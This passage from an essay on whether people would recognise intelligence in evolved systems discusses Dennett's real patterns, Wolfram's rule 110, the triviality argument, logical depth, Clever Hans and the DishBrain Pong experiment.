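The philosopher Daniel Dennett linked minds to interpretation without requiring speech. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. Anyone can predict that a person will duck a thrown brick, but it would be hopeless to predict this by tracing the light into their eye and the signals through their nerves. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs are real as long as talk of them has this predictive power.

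He counted a pattern in data as real if the data have a description shorter than a complete list of their parts, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example is a picture of 900 dots in which each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, with some random errors. A complete list takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes about 90 bits plus the rule. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the best code still needs only about 730 bits plus the rule. If half are wrong, the rule saves nothing because the errors have erased the pattern.

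A mind would be a pattern in behaviour. Dennett illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, keeps its present state if exactly two are, and is off otherwise. With this rule, someone could build a universal computer out of cells, and so a chess player. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see all of it would see only a haze. But a viewer who guessed that the haze was playing chess could work out its likely next move in their head, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

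The rule and the starting state already give the makers of such a system a short and perfect description of it. The intentional stance would only save them computation, and they may not notice that they lack this stance because they can just run the program and see what happens. People have to interpret one another because they can't simulate a brain.

Dennett also gives a reason to expect such patterns in evolved systems. Selection preserves behaviour that follows principles of good design, even when nothing in the system states those principles. A bird's wing is well suited to the laws of aerodynamics without containing them. An evolved program might likewise behave as if it followed a sensible rule that nobody could find in its code.

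On Dennett's account, an evolved system that nobody can interpret has no mind to miss if treating it as an agent would never improve anyone's predictions. If doing so would improve them but nobody has found the right interpretation, the system has a mind that people have missed.

Pascal Engel (1995) objected in *Le patternalisme de Dennett* that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes. With a large enough codebook, an observer could match any changing haze to any game of chess by assigning each state of the haze to whichever move came next. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, which requires that a short program can compute the interpretation. That would exclude the codebook, which has to grow with every move. Dennett's betting test gives similar protection, because a codebook written after the game would not help anyone bet on the next move.

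Dennett accepts that two interpretations might predict a system equally well overall and still disagree about particular cases. He thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which is right. But both interpreters would be treating the system as an agent, so neither would have overlooked it.

### Recognisable in principle, or recognised

A system's intelligence is recognisable in principle if some interpretation and set of tests would reveal it. People would actually recognise it only if they found that interpretation and ran those tests in the time they had. Davidson and Dennett argue about recognisability in principle, and Dennett says explicitly that actual recognition doesn't follow from it. Other creatures might easily see patterns that people can't. Even the black and white bars would be very hard to spot if someone rewrote the dots as base-16 digits, because each digit stands for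 four dots and the bars are ten dots wide.

A short description can also be extremely hard to find. Dennett points out that a computer's "random" number generator is a short program whose output looks patternless. If the interpretation of an evolved system takes 100 bits to write down, an observer who tried a billion candidates a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Convergence could narrow the search. If Minsky is right, counting, objects and goals are among the first hypotheses to try. Otherwise, observers might never find Dennett's pattern, even if it exists.

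In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguished what exists from what humans could ever conceive, and questioned whether everything real is recognisable even in principle. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, reconstructs the argument. People with a permanent mental age of nine can't grasp some things that other adults understand. There might likewise be beings who understand things that no ordinary adult could. Nagel called the opposing view a form of idealism and attributed it to Davidson.

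Edward replies that Nagel has only explained why his view is intuitive, and has not answered his opponents' reasons for departing from it. But Edward gives a better example of the same possibility. A child who can play chess watches a player resign because the opponent can force checkmate in four moves. The players explain why, using only concepts the child has, but the child still can't follow. So Davidson might be right that people could state every truth about an evolved system in a human language, even if no human could understand some of those statements. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* defends Davidson in this way.

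The child struggles to understand how the player wins, but could still see that the same player beats one opponent after another. Nagel's argument therefore casts more doubt on whether humans could explain an evolved system than on whether they would notice its success. But the child knows what counts as winning. If a system pursued a goal that humans could not conceive of, they might watch it succeed repeatedly and see only changes of state. Nagel shows that this is a coherent possibility, though not that it is likely. It is hardly a worry for the robot that crosses a room, because its makers chose the goal.

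### Signals that look like noise

Physics provides a more exact case of something meaningful that an observer could overlook. Lachmann, Newman and Moore proved that the most efficient radio message looks like heat to a receiver who does not know the code. Their paper, Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication* (2004), starts from Claude Shannon's measure of the information that a message carries on average,

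S = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of sending message *i*. With no other constraint, S is largest when all messages are equally likely. Suppose that a source sends 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise. Each symbol then carries only about 0.47 bits, so an efficient code can shorten 1,000 symbols to about 470. Any regularity left in the shortened message would allow further shortening. A perfectly shortened message therefore has none, and looks like a series of coin tosses.

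A radio sender also has a limited supply of energy. Lachmann and colleagues asked which mixture of messages carries the most information for a given average energy, if the sender may use any number of photons, the particles of light. Shannon's formula has the same form as the one for entropy in the physics of heat, so the answer was already known. If ε is the energy of a photon in a particular state, the average number of photons in that state is

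⟨*n*⟩ = 1/(e^(βε) − 1),

where β is the inverse of a temperature set by the energy budget. Black-body radiation, the glow of a warm object in equilibrium, has the same distribution. Most stars and planets give off something close to it. A receiver who looked for patterns within particular frequencies would find none, because any pattern would mean that the sender had wasted some capacity.

The proof is a thought experiment in which the sender arranges light in any desired way inside a perfectly reflecting tube and then opens one end. Lachmann and colleagues don't show how anyone could build a transmitter that reached the limit. The full disguise also requires a receiver that can measure where each photon arrives or its sideways momentum. Most receivers can't, and the best signal for them has the spectrum that a warm object would have in a one-dimensional world, which is easy to tell from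 ordinary heat. The same holds for a broadcast to receivers in unknown places. An astronomer who picked up such a signal could notice that it was odd without being able to read it.

The proof also leaves out interference. According to *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), when there is interference, the best signal puts its power where the noise is weakest, so that signal and noise add up to a constant there. Its spectrum then depends on the surroundings and need not look like heat. Evolved programs may have little reason to approach such a limit anyway, because nothing pushes them towards perfectly efficient messages unless sending a signal puts them at some disadvantage.

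The result applies most directly to an observer who has only the message. On Dennett's definition, an optimally coded stream contains no pattern by itself, because nobody can shorten it. But there may be a pattern in how the stream relates to what its sender and receiver do. Suppose that two evolved programs find energy together while exchanging what looks like noise. An experimenter could replace the exchange with real noise. If the programs then stopped finding energy, the experimenter would know that the signals mattered, without decoding any of them. This test works only if the programs do something that the experimenter can recognise as success.

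## The case that no line divides intelligence from complexity

Levin and Minsky disagree about how easily people would notice an intelligent system, but both think intelligence is distinct from mere complexity. The physicist Stephen Wolfram doubts that it is. He argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that a storm and a brain perform equally sophisticated computations, and he thinks anything else people mean by intelligence comes down to details of being human.

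### A rule that can run any program

Wolfram's main evidence comes from cellular automata like the one that drew nested triangles from a single 1. The most important is rule 110, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

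In other words, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, except where all three cells are 1. The bottom line, 01101110, is 110 in binary, hence the name. From a single 1, with only 0s beyond the edges, the first eight rows are:

```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
01110011
11010111
```

Over thousands of steps, small structures appear that keep their shape as they move across a regular background and change when they collide.

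By 1985, Wolfram suspected that rule 110 was universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it could carry out any computation a computer can. He later gave the problem to a young assistant, Matthew Cook. Wolfram recalls that after a few months Cook became convinced that nobody would ever prove it, but then found the main elements of a proof in 1994.

Cook showed in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* that rule 110 can imitate a cyclic tag system, a kind of system already known to be universal. A cyclic tag system takes a string of 0s and 1s and a list of blocks, which it uses in rotation. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current block to the end. With the blocks 11 and 10, the string 1 becomes 11, then 110, 1011 and 01110. The next step deletes a 0 and adds nothing, leaving 1110. Cook arranged the moving structures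 of rule 110 so that their collisions carry out these deletions and additions. Richard (2008) later gave a proof that avoids Cook's long combinatorial arguments.

Cook's proof needs a starting row with repeating patterns that stretch forever in both directions. According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether the rule is universal when started from a finite pattern such as the single 1 above.

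### One highest level

Wolfram generalised from such cases to his principle of computational equivalence. He claims that almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple reaches essentially the same highest level of computational sophistication. He also claims that the behaviour such a system actually produces is a computation as sophisticated as any other, which is a stronger claim than that universal systems are common.

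If Wolfram is right, human observers have no general advantage over the systems they study. For the rule that drew nested triangles, a person can find the state of one cell after a million steps by comparing only about 20 pairs of binary digits. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 110, and Wolfram thinks most complex systems have none, so the only way to find out what they will do is to run them or do an equal amount of work. He adds that even these systems have some aspects that an observer can predict with less work. Dennett's intentional stance would be useful if it picked out one of those aspects.

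Rule 110 is one proven case of universality, but the principle covers almost everything. Wolfram describes the principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition. *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a critical review, notes that he states it only in words, as mathematicians do with some other broad claims about computing.

The phrase "obviously simple" is a problem for Wolfram's principle. One common kind of random-number generator multiplies its last number by a constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by another. The output looks irregular, but anyone who knows the constants can jump ahead a million steps with fewer than 30 multiplications. Wolfram could treat the generator as an exception. He could also call it obviously simple to someone who knows the shortcut, but then whether the principle covers a system would depend on what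 the observer knows.

### From computation to intelligence

In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), Wolfram imagines a spacecraft that finds a planet covered in swirling patterns. It sends a probe, and the patterns change slightly. It sends another, and soon there is a kind of conversation. Most people would say nothing there is intelligent, because it is all just physics. The spacecraft then returns to Earth, where its radio signal gets a reply from a phone tower or an amateur radio operator, which is also just physics. The principle rules out the objection that physics on Earth has produced something more sophisticated.

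If intelligence is the ability to perform sophisticated computations, then the swirling planet and the weather are both intelligent. Anyone who rejects this has to say what else intelligence requires. In Wolfram's view, the ability to form abstract representations can't be the extra requirement, because features of any computation can count as representations of its input. He guesses that no general definition of intelligence exists, and that any workable definition will depend on specific details of human intelligence.

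Wolfram (2018), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, reaches the same conclusion about life. As a child, he heard about spacecraft that would test Martian soil by feeding it sugar and checking whether the sugar was metabolised. He doubts that this is a good definition of life in general. People can easily tell what is alive on Earth because all known life shares a history, and therefore details such as proteins, cell membranes and DNA. He thinks people recognise intelligence in a similar way.

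People also rely on shared purposes to recognise intelligence. Wolfram points out that it is hard to tell whether a splash of paint is meant as art without knowing the cultural background. Purposes also change over time, so someone from a few centuries ago might see no point in walking on a treadmill. People may even see purpose in something because they fail to predict it. In *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), Wolfram suggests that the wind, unlike a falling ball, seems to make choices because people can't readily predict it.

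On this view, an evolved program with complicated behaviour is already as sophisticated as its makers. They can overlook only a connection between its behaviour and something they care about. Wolfram's example is rule 30, another cellular automaton, which people use as a good source of pseudorandom numbers although they don't understand even fairly basic things about it. He thinks there is no further fact about whether it is really intelligent.

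### Being able to compute and having a goal

A computer with no software could run a chess program, but it isn't playing chess. In *Complexity in the Universe* (1994), the physicist Charles Bennett similarly argues that universality shows what a system could do, not what it has done. He mentions a proof that a single particle moving in a suitably complicated box is universal. From one starting state, the particle will enter a certain region if and only if White has a winning strategy in chess. From most others, its path has nothing to do with chess.

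Wolfram can accept this, because his principle also covers the computations that systems actually perform. But two equally sophisticated computations can do very different things. A storm and a chess program might be equally hard to predict, yet only the program reaches checkmate from many positions.

At least one relevant distinction, whether a system has a goal, doesn't depend on human details. Having a goal in Pezzulo and Levin's weak sense doesn't require sophisticated computation, since a thermostat has one. A storm may compute a great deal without steering towards anything. An experimenter can look for a goal by disturbing the system, and needs no shared history with it.

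The test could also give a surprising result for Jupiter's Great Red Spot, which Wolfram uses to illustrate his planet. The storm has lasted well over a century, but only an experiment could show whether it restores itself after a disturbance, and in how many different ways.

Wolfram could reply that this criterion lets in thermostats, and that anyone who excludes them is relying on human ideas about worthwhile goals. But an observer could instead count how many kinds of obstacle a system can overcome. A thermostat would score low and a crow high. This scale has no sharp boundary, and Wolfram may be right in that respect, but systems can still be ranked on it.

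### Finding a program in a rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain kind. If he is right, even this answer is in doubt, because some description will fit any goal, and there may be no fact about which goal a program pursues. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof step by step before criticising it.

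Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock can be matched to a machine that only alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside keep altering the rock, so it is never in the same physical state twice. Suppose *s*₁ to *s*₇ are its states in successive minutes, A stands for "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇", and B stands for "*s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock then passes through A, B, A, B, A, B and A, just as the machine would. With other labels, it would match seven steps of a chess program. Philosophers call this the triviality argument because it would make statements about what an object computes trivially true.

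Chalmers replies that a machine is more than the list of states it passed through. Whenever it is in state A, it must go to B, however it got into A. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, Putnam's construction would not determine what came next. The machine may also have states that never occurred during those seven minutes, and the rock must have something that corresponds to them.

Chalmers then repairs the proof. Suppose the object contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives another series of states, and together these are enough to cover the states the machine never reached. The object then meets his conditions for any machine without input. If it also keeps a record of its inputs, it meets them for any machine that gives the same outputs. So a device that always prints 0 would count as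 one that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 regardless.

Chalmers concludes that such machines are too simple to describe a mind, because their states have no internal parts. In a brain or a cellular automaton, many parts vary separately and affect one another, so he requires each part of the machine to correspond to a separate region of the object. The clock and dial are then not enough, and for the same trick to work, every region would have to store the history of all the others. With three regions, each record would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps, so the object would soon outgrow the known universe.

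*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) answers that over a limited time any open system still goes through the states of a program's run. Even if that is true, it is not enough for intelligence in the sense used here, because an ability includes what a system would do in other conditions. A recording of a chess game goes through the same positions as the game, but it can't respond to a different move.

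Shagrir argues that even on theories like Chalmers's, one system may carry out several different complex computations at once. An observer could correctly identify one of them and overlook another.

### A waterfall that plays chess

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) gives a reply that depends less on what counts as a cause. He considers a waterfall, which turns each possible starting state into a different final state. To claim that the waterfall plays chess, someone could label each starting state with a chess position and the matching final state with a good move, but they would have to know the good moves already.

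Aaronson argues that anyone using the waterfall to choose a chess move would need one procedure to turn the position into a starting state and another to read a move from the final state. He conjectures that any chess program that uses the waterfall could be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't, and that needs similar amounts of time and memory. If he is right, the translation procedures do all the computation needed to choose the move, and the waterfall contributes nothing. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) adopts the same argument. Aaronson has not proved his conjecture, and a proof would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls.

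He also draws a general rule from the way computer scientists compare problems. To find the hardest of the problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly, they look for one whose solution would help a weak program, such as one with very little working memory, solve all the others. The program has to be weak because a program that only had to be quick could solve the others without help, so every problem would count as hardest. His rule is that an observer's interpretation of a system should similarly be too weak to solve the problem by itself.

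A limit on time adds to Millhouse's requirement that a short program compute the interpretation. A program that searches every possible line of play in chess is short, though hopelessly slow. It could pass a test of length while choosing all the waterfall's moves itself, but a time limit would exclude it.

Wolfram doesn't rely on the triviality argument, but some of his examples come close to it. He strongly suspects that the pattern of rule 30 contains essentially any possible computation somewhere, even if nobody could find it in practice. *Stephen Wolfram*, by Ben Guarino, reports that Wolfram suggested in a talk that there might be intelligence of a sort in the digits of pi. But if finding a good chess move in those digits takes as much work as choosing one, finding it is no evidence that the digits are intelligent. Rule 110 is a stronger example, because Cook's method translates every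 cyclic tag system in the same way, without relying on knowledge of how the system's computation will end.

### Crystals, noise and working programs

Intelligent systems are not necessarily more complex than others by the best-known measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Consider three strings of a million bits each. The first describes a crystal by repeating 01, so a very short program can print it. The second is a record of coin tosses, and almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits can produce it. The third is a working program, such as an evolved robot controller. Its parts have to fit together, so some are partly predictable from others, and its complexity would usually lie between those of the crystal and the coin tosses.

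Noise therefore has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, and Bennett concludes that Kolmogorov complexity measures randomness, even in organised objects. For example, proteins that seem to do the same job in different species can differ by several per cent, and these accidental differences take extra bits to describe.

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could calculate it for any string. Adding perhaps 1,000 bits of instructions would make a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that string would then have a complexity of at most 11,000 bits, because an 11,000-bit program printed it, which is a contradiction. An observer can show that an object is simple by finding a short program for it, but has no general method for showing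 that no short program exists.

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how much computation it takes to produce an object. The rule, the single starting 1 and the number of steps fully describe the millionth row of rule 110, so its Kolmogorov complexity is almost as low as the crystal's, however intricate the row looks.

Bennett proposed logical depth to measure this work. It is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces the object. Since a slightly longer program may be much faster, the exact definition allows some extra length. In the version that Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2013), in *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, study, the depth of a string *x* is

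depth_b(*x*) = min {time(*p*) : *p* prints *x* and |*p*| ≤ K(*x*) + *b*},

where K(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, |*p*| is the length of program *p*, and *b* is the extra length allowed.

On this measure, the crystal and the noise are both shallow. A short loop quickly prints the crystal, and the shortest program for the noise more or less contains the whole string and copies it out. A fossil is deep because it could not plausibly have arisen without a long evolution. The second million digits of pi may also be deep, since the known short programs for them take a long time to run, but nobody has proved it.

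| Object | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Solves problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Very low | Low | No |
| Random string | Highest | Low | No |
| Fossil | Between the two | High | No |
| Working program | Usually between the two | High or low | Yes |

An evolved program may be deep, in Bennett's sense, if it contains evidence of a long history of selection. That depth comes from its history and would remain if nobody ever ran the program again. Bennett wanted to measure structure rather than function, and he intended his measure to count a dead body or a book as complex.

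A capable program can also be shallow. The shortest program that does a certain job can't be compressed much further, because then a still shorter program would do the same job. The quickest short way to produce it is to copy it out, so it is as shallow as noise. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) calls an object "ambitious" if it makes a computer start a long computation that eventually ends, and notes that such an object may be shallow and even random.

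Depth also does not measure quick learning. Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast process involving chance is unlikely to. A shallow program that worked out how to solve a new kind of problem within a second would therefore gain little depth, although Minsky thought that such speed distinguishes intelligence.

Depth also has technical problems. An observer can prove that an object is deep only with exponential effort, and can never prove that it is shallow. Antunes and colleagues found strings whose depth changes enormously when *b* increases by a single bit.

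Another of Bennett's ideas comes closer to intelligence. He calls a deep object "wise" if it makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects quick to produce. An efficient guide to the solutions of many hard problems would be wise. This definition depends on what the object is good for, but someone has to decide which problems are interesting. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence instead averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and uses Kolmogorov complexity only to weight them.

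## The case that false alarms are the likelier mistake

If complexity is no guide to intelligence, observers impressed by complicated behaviour will sometimes see intelligence where there is none. Sceptics think people make this mistake more often than they overlook real intelligence. Their evidence includes a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and a dish of neurons that seemed to play a video game.

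### Complicated paths and simple machines

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is full of turns and hard to describe, but the ant only knows roughly where home is and turns aside whenever something blocks its way. The complexity of the path comes mostly from the beach. Simon thought the complexity of people's behaviour also comes largely from their surroundings.

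An evolved robot could mislead an observer even more. Suppose the robot with a fixed list of 100 moves had evolved in a room full of chairs. It would weave between them to the exit, and a visitor might think it could see. But if someone moved a chair into its path, the robot would drive into it. Simon's ant, by contrast, would still get home if someone rearranged the pebbles. We can learn little about the ant's intelligence from the shape of its path, but its arrival by many different paths is evidence of the kind James wanted.

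The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined some even simpler machines in *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two back wheels. Each sensor drives the motor on its own side, and brighter light makes the motor run faster. A lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster, so the vehicle swings away to the right. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. Braitenberg suggested that people who didn't know the wiring would call the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive.

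In *Vehicles*, Valentino Braitenberg concluded that inventing a machine is easier than working out from its behaviour how it works, and that people who try to work it out tend to overestimate its complexity. He also imagines builders who copy vehicles with occasional mistakes and lose those that fall off a table. These builders may end up with good vehicles that they don't understand. Makers of evolved systems are in the same position, so they may overestimate their own creations.

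However, the second vehicle does steer towards the lamp from many starting points, which gives it a goal in Pezzulo and Levin's weak sense. An observer could test the limits of this ability by putting a sheet of glass in front of the lamp. The vehicle would push against the glass, as James's iron filings pressed against the card, and the observer would learn without seeing the wiring that it can't get round obstacles.

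### Triangles with personalities

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel tested whether people describe simple movements in this way. They made a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with an opening like a door, and asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in terms of geometry. Two saw birds, and most of the others saw people who fought, chased each other or hid.

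This shows how readily people describe things as if they had minds, but not that the students believed the shapes had them. Someone who says that a cartoon mouse is frightened doesn't think the drawing has feelings. Heider and Simmel had also moved the shapes by hand, so the students were watching movements that people had planned.

*Do Triangles Play Tricks?* (Abell, Happé and Frith, 2000) offered a fairer test by comparing animated triangles that appeared to trick or coax each other with triangles that drifted about at random. Adults used far less language about mental states when describing the random triangles, so people can tell some purposeful-looking movement from aimless movement. But an evolved system can look purposeful for the same reason Braitenberg's vehicles do, and this experiment doesn't show that people would see through that.

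### The horse that knew the answers

In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired teacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans, who appeared to add, read and tell the time, answering questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904, a commission that included a zoo director and a circus manager found no trickery, and Hans could answer strangers when von Osten was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then investigated and published his results in 1907.

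Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. He held up number cards, sometimes without looking at them. Hans tapped the right number about 98% of the time when the questioner knew it, and about 8% when the questioner didn't. In another test, two people each whispered a number into Hans's ear, so that no human knew the sum, and he nearly always failed. Pfungst also used blinkers to control whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could, and in 6% when he couldn't.

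Pfungst found the signal by watching the questioners closely. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could make Hans start and stop by copying these movements, without asking anything. He then played the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping out numbers that other people were thinking of, and most of them gave him the same signals without realising it.

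The commission had looked for deliberate signals, but honest questioners were giving accidental ones. The case was a false alarm about arithmetic, but the commission also missed Hans's real ability to read movements so small that its members had not noticed them. Pfungst corrected both mistakes by separating the horse from everyone who knew the answer.

### The preference for lower explanations

The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule against such mistakes in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Under Morgan's canon, nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him push his head through the railings in various places until he lifted the latch by accident, and Tony then took weeks to do it smoothly. A passer-by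 who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

Frans de Waal and the philosopher Elliott Sober have objected that preferring the lower explanation by default is itself a bias. If the evidence fits two explanations equally well, choosing the lower one avoids false alarms but risks more misses. Simon Fitzpatrick proposed in *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008) that researchers suspend judgement until the evidence favours one explanation. Morgan's treatment of Tony fits this advice, since he relied on his observations of how the dog learned.

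The canon is even harder to apply to programs, because a lower explanation always exists. Every move of the lizard pattern follows from the rule governing its cells. The same is true of the self-sorting lists of numbers in which Levin's group reports unexpected problem-solving. If a complete low-level account were enough to rule out intelligence, the physics of the brain would rule it out in people too. A sceptic needs a rival explanation that predicts different behaviour, as Pfungst had when he hid the questioner.

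Sceptics could also defend caution by arguing that intelligence is rare among evolved systems. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten intelligent systems and wrongly flags one in 20 of the rest. If 10 of 1,000 systems are intelligent, the test will miss one and raise about 50 false alarms. If 500 are intelligent, it will miss 50 and raise 25 false alarms. For this test, false alarms outnumber misses whenever fewer than a third of the systems are intelligent.

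This is a good argument if intelligence is rare, but nobody knows how rare it is. Levin would expect it to be much more common than a sceptic would, and they can't settle that disagreement by counting positive results from a test whose accuracy they dispute. The calculation also covers only systems that someone tests. It leaves out candidates that an evolutionary algorithm discards before anyone examines them, which can add misses but no false alarms.

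### Three objections to diverse intelligence

Some critics think that research on diverse intelligence already contains many false alarms. Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise and answer three of their objections.

The philosopher Fred Adams (2018) argues that people who attribute learning or decisions to cells and plants are stretching these words. He thinks real cognition requires representations that are about something, can be wrong about it, and represent it in a particular way. For example, a person can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus.

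Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that developing bodies have basic forms of these features. In planarian flatworms, a stable pattern of voltages across the tissues determines how many heads the worm will grow if injured. Researchers can rewrite this pattern, so a worm with one head may carry the pattern for two. The pattern therefore concerns a state that doesn't yet exist. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that cells can misread such patterns and build abnormal bodies.

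This is a partial answer. The voltage pattern is more like an instruction than a record, and an instruction isn't false when it isn't carried out. Cells that misread the pattern are a better example of error, although Adams could call this a malfunction. Chis-Ciure and Levin also point out that the voltages are an arbitrary code, but an arbitrary code need not distinguish two ways of thinking about the same thing. Adams therefore has a reasonable case that the worms don't have beliefs. But a system might meet James's criterion without meeting Adams's conditions for cognition.

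Carrie Figdor (2022), another philosopher, objects to the "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". Biologists often identify traits by their descent as well as by what they do. A bat's wing and a human arm are versions of the same inherited limb, whereas a bat's wing and a fly's wing evolved separately. Figdor argues that cognitive functions likewise evolve together with the parts that carry them out, so researchers can't detach memory from its history in one lineage and assign it to another lineage.

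Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that calling a system cognitive is a claim about which methods work for interacting with it. They allow that different observers may usefully describe the same system in different ways, but a description must lead to discoveries to be justified. A false description can also be useful, however. Anyone who treated Hans as good at arithmetic would have predicted his answers very well, as long as Hans could see a questioner who knew them. A description's usefulness is therefore good evidence for it only if it remains useful in tests designed to show that it is false.

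They could have answered Figdor more simply by pointing out that flies and bats can both fly, even though their wings evolved separately. The question here is what a system can do, and separate origins don't settle that. Her objection is stronger against inferring that a cell's memory works like an animal's, or that it comes with the animal's other abilities.

The third objection is about evidence. Loy and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on associative learning, in which an organism learns that one event goes with another, as Pavlov's dogs did with a bell and food. They found that the results for single-celled organisms were limited and that researchers had been unable to replicate some of them. The organisms included the bacterium *E. coli*, the pond-dwelling *Paramecium* and the slime mould *Physarum*. A cell that has received two stimuli may become more responsive to everything,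 so to show association, an experimenter has to compare cells that received the stimuli together with cells that received them separately.

Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult and welcome the correction. They remain optimistic because of other results, many of them from Levin's own work, and they quote the biologist Lars Chittka's view that no clear line separates simple learning from cognition. That view is their weakest answer, because the lack of a clear line is no reason to believe in an effect that other laboratories can't reproduce. But the objection about reproducibility concerns particular experiments and doesn't apply to the newt tubules or the regrown flatworm heads.

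### DishBrain

DishBrain, a system grown from neurons, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a striking result is a false alarm. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) reported that its flat layers of neurons had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong.

The researchers took some neurons from mouse embryos and grew others from human stem cells. They placed roughly 800,000 to a million cells on a chip with about 26,000 electrodes. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells with pulses. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. The computer counted the cells' electrical signals in two other areas every ten milliseconds, and the paddle moved up or down depending on which area was more active.

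Neurons in a dish have no built-in drive to hit a ball, so Kagan and colleagues relied on the free energy principle, the theory that self-organising systems act to make their inputs more predictable. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same brief, regular burst. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. If the theory was right, the neurons would change their activity to avoid the random pulses, and the paddle would hit the ball more often.

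The main experiment compared the first five minutes of each session with the last fifteen. It included three kinds of control:

| Group | What moved the paddle | Signals about the ball | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | Living cells | Yes | 101, from 9 cultures |
| Human neurons | Living cells | Yes | 138, from 11 cultures |
| Rest | Living cells | No | 42, from 20 cultures |
| Fluid only | Electrical noise on a chip without cells | Yes | 80, from 6 chips |
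| Simulation | Random numbers | Simulated | 38, from 3 random seeds |

Only the mouse and human neurons improved. By the last fifteen minutes, they kept the ball in play longer on average than any of the controls. For the human neurons, Kagan and colleagues report a *t* value of 10.44. Dividing it by the square root of the 138 sessions gives a standardised effect of about 0.9, so the average gain was nearly as large as the standard deviation of the gains. That is conventionally a large effect, but it doesn't mean the neurons played well. The researchers counted any rally of more than three hits as long.

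The statistics also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The reported *p* value, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, is what a test gives if all 138 sessions are independent. But the sessions came from only 11 cultures, and those with the same culture probably resemble each other. The human neurons also began worse than the fluid and the simulation, so part of their gain was recovery from a poor start. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the neurons may have started poorly because they were exploring.

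A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses, some had silence after a miss, and some received no feedback, with the ball bouncing off the wall behind the paddle and continuing. Only the cultures that received the usual pulses improved during a session. The cultures that had silence still did better than those that received no feedback, perhaps because the ball restarted unpredictably after a miss.

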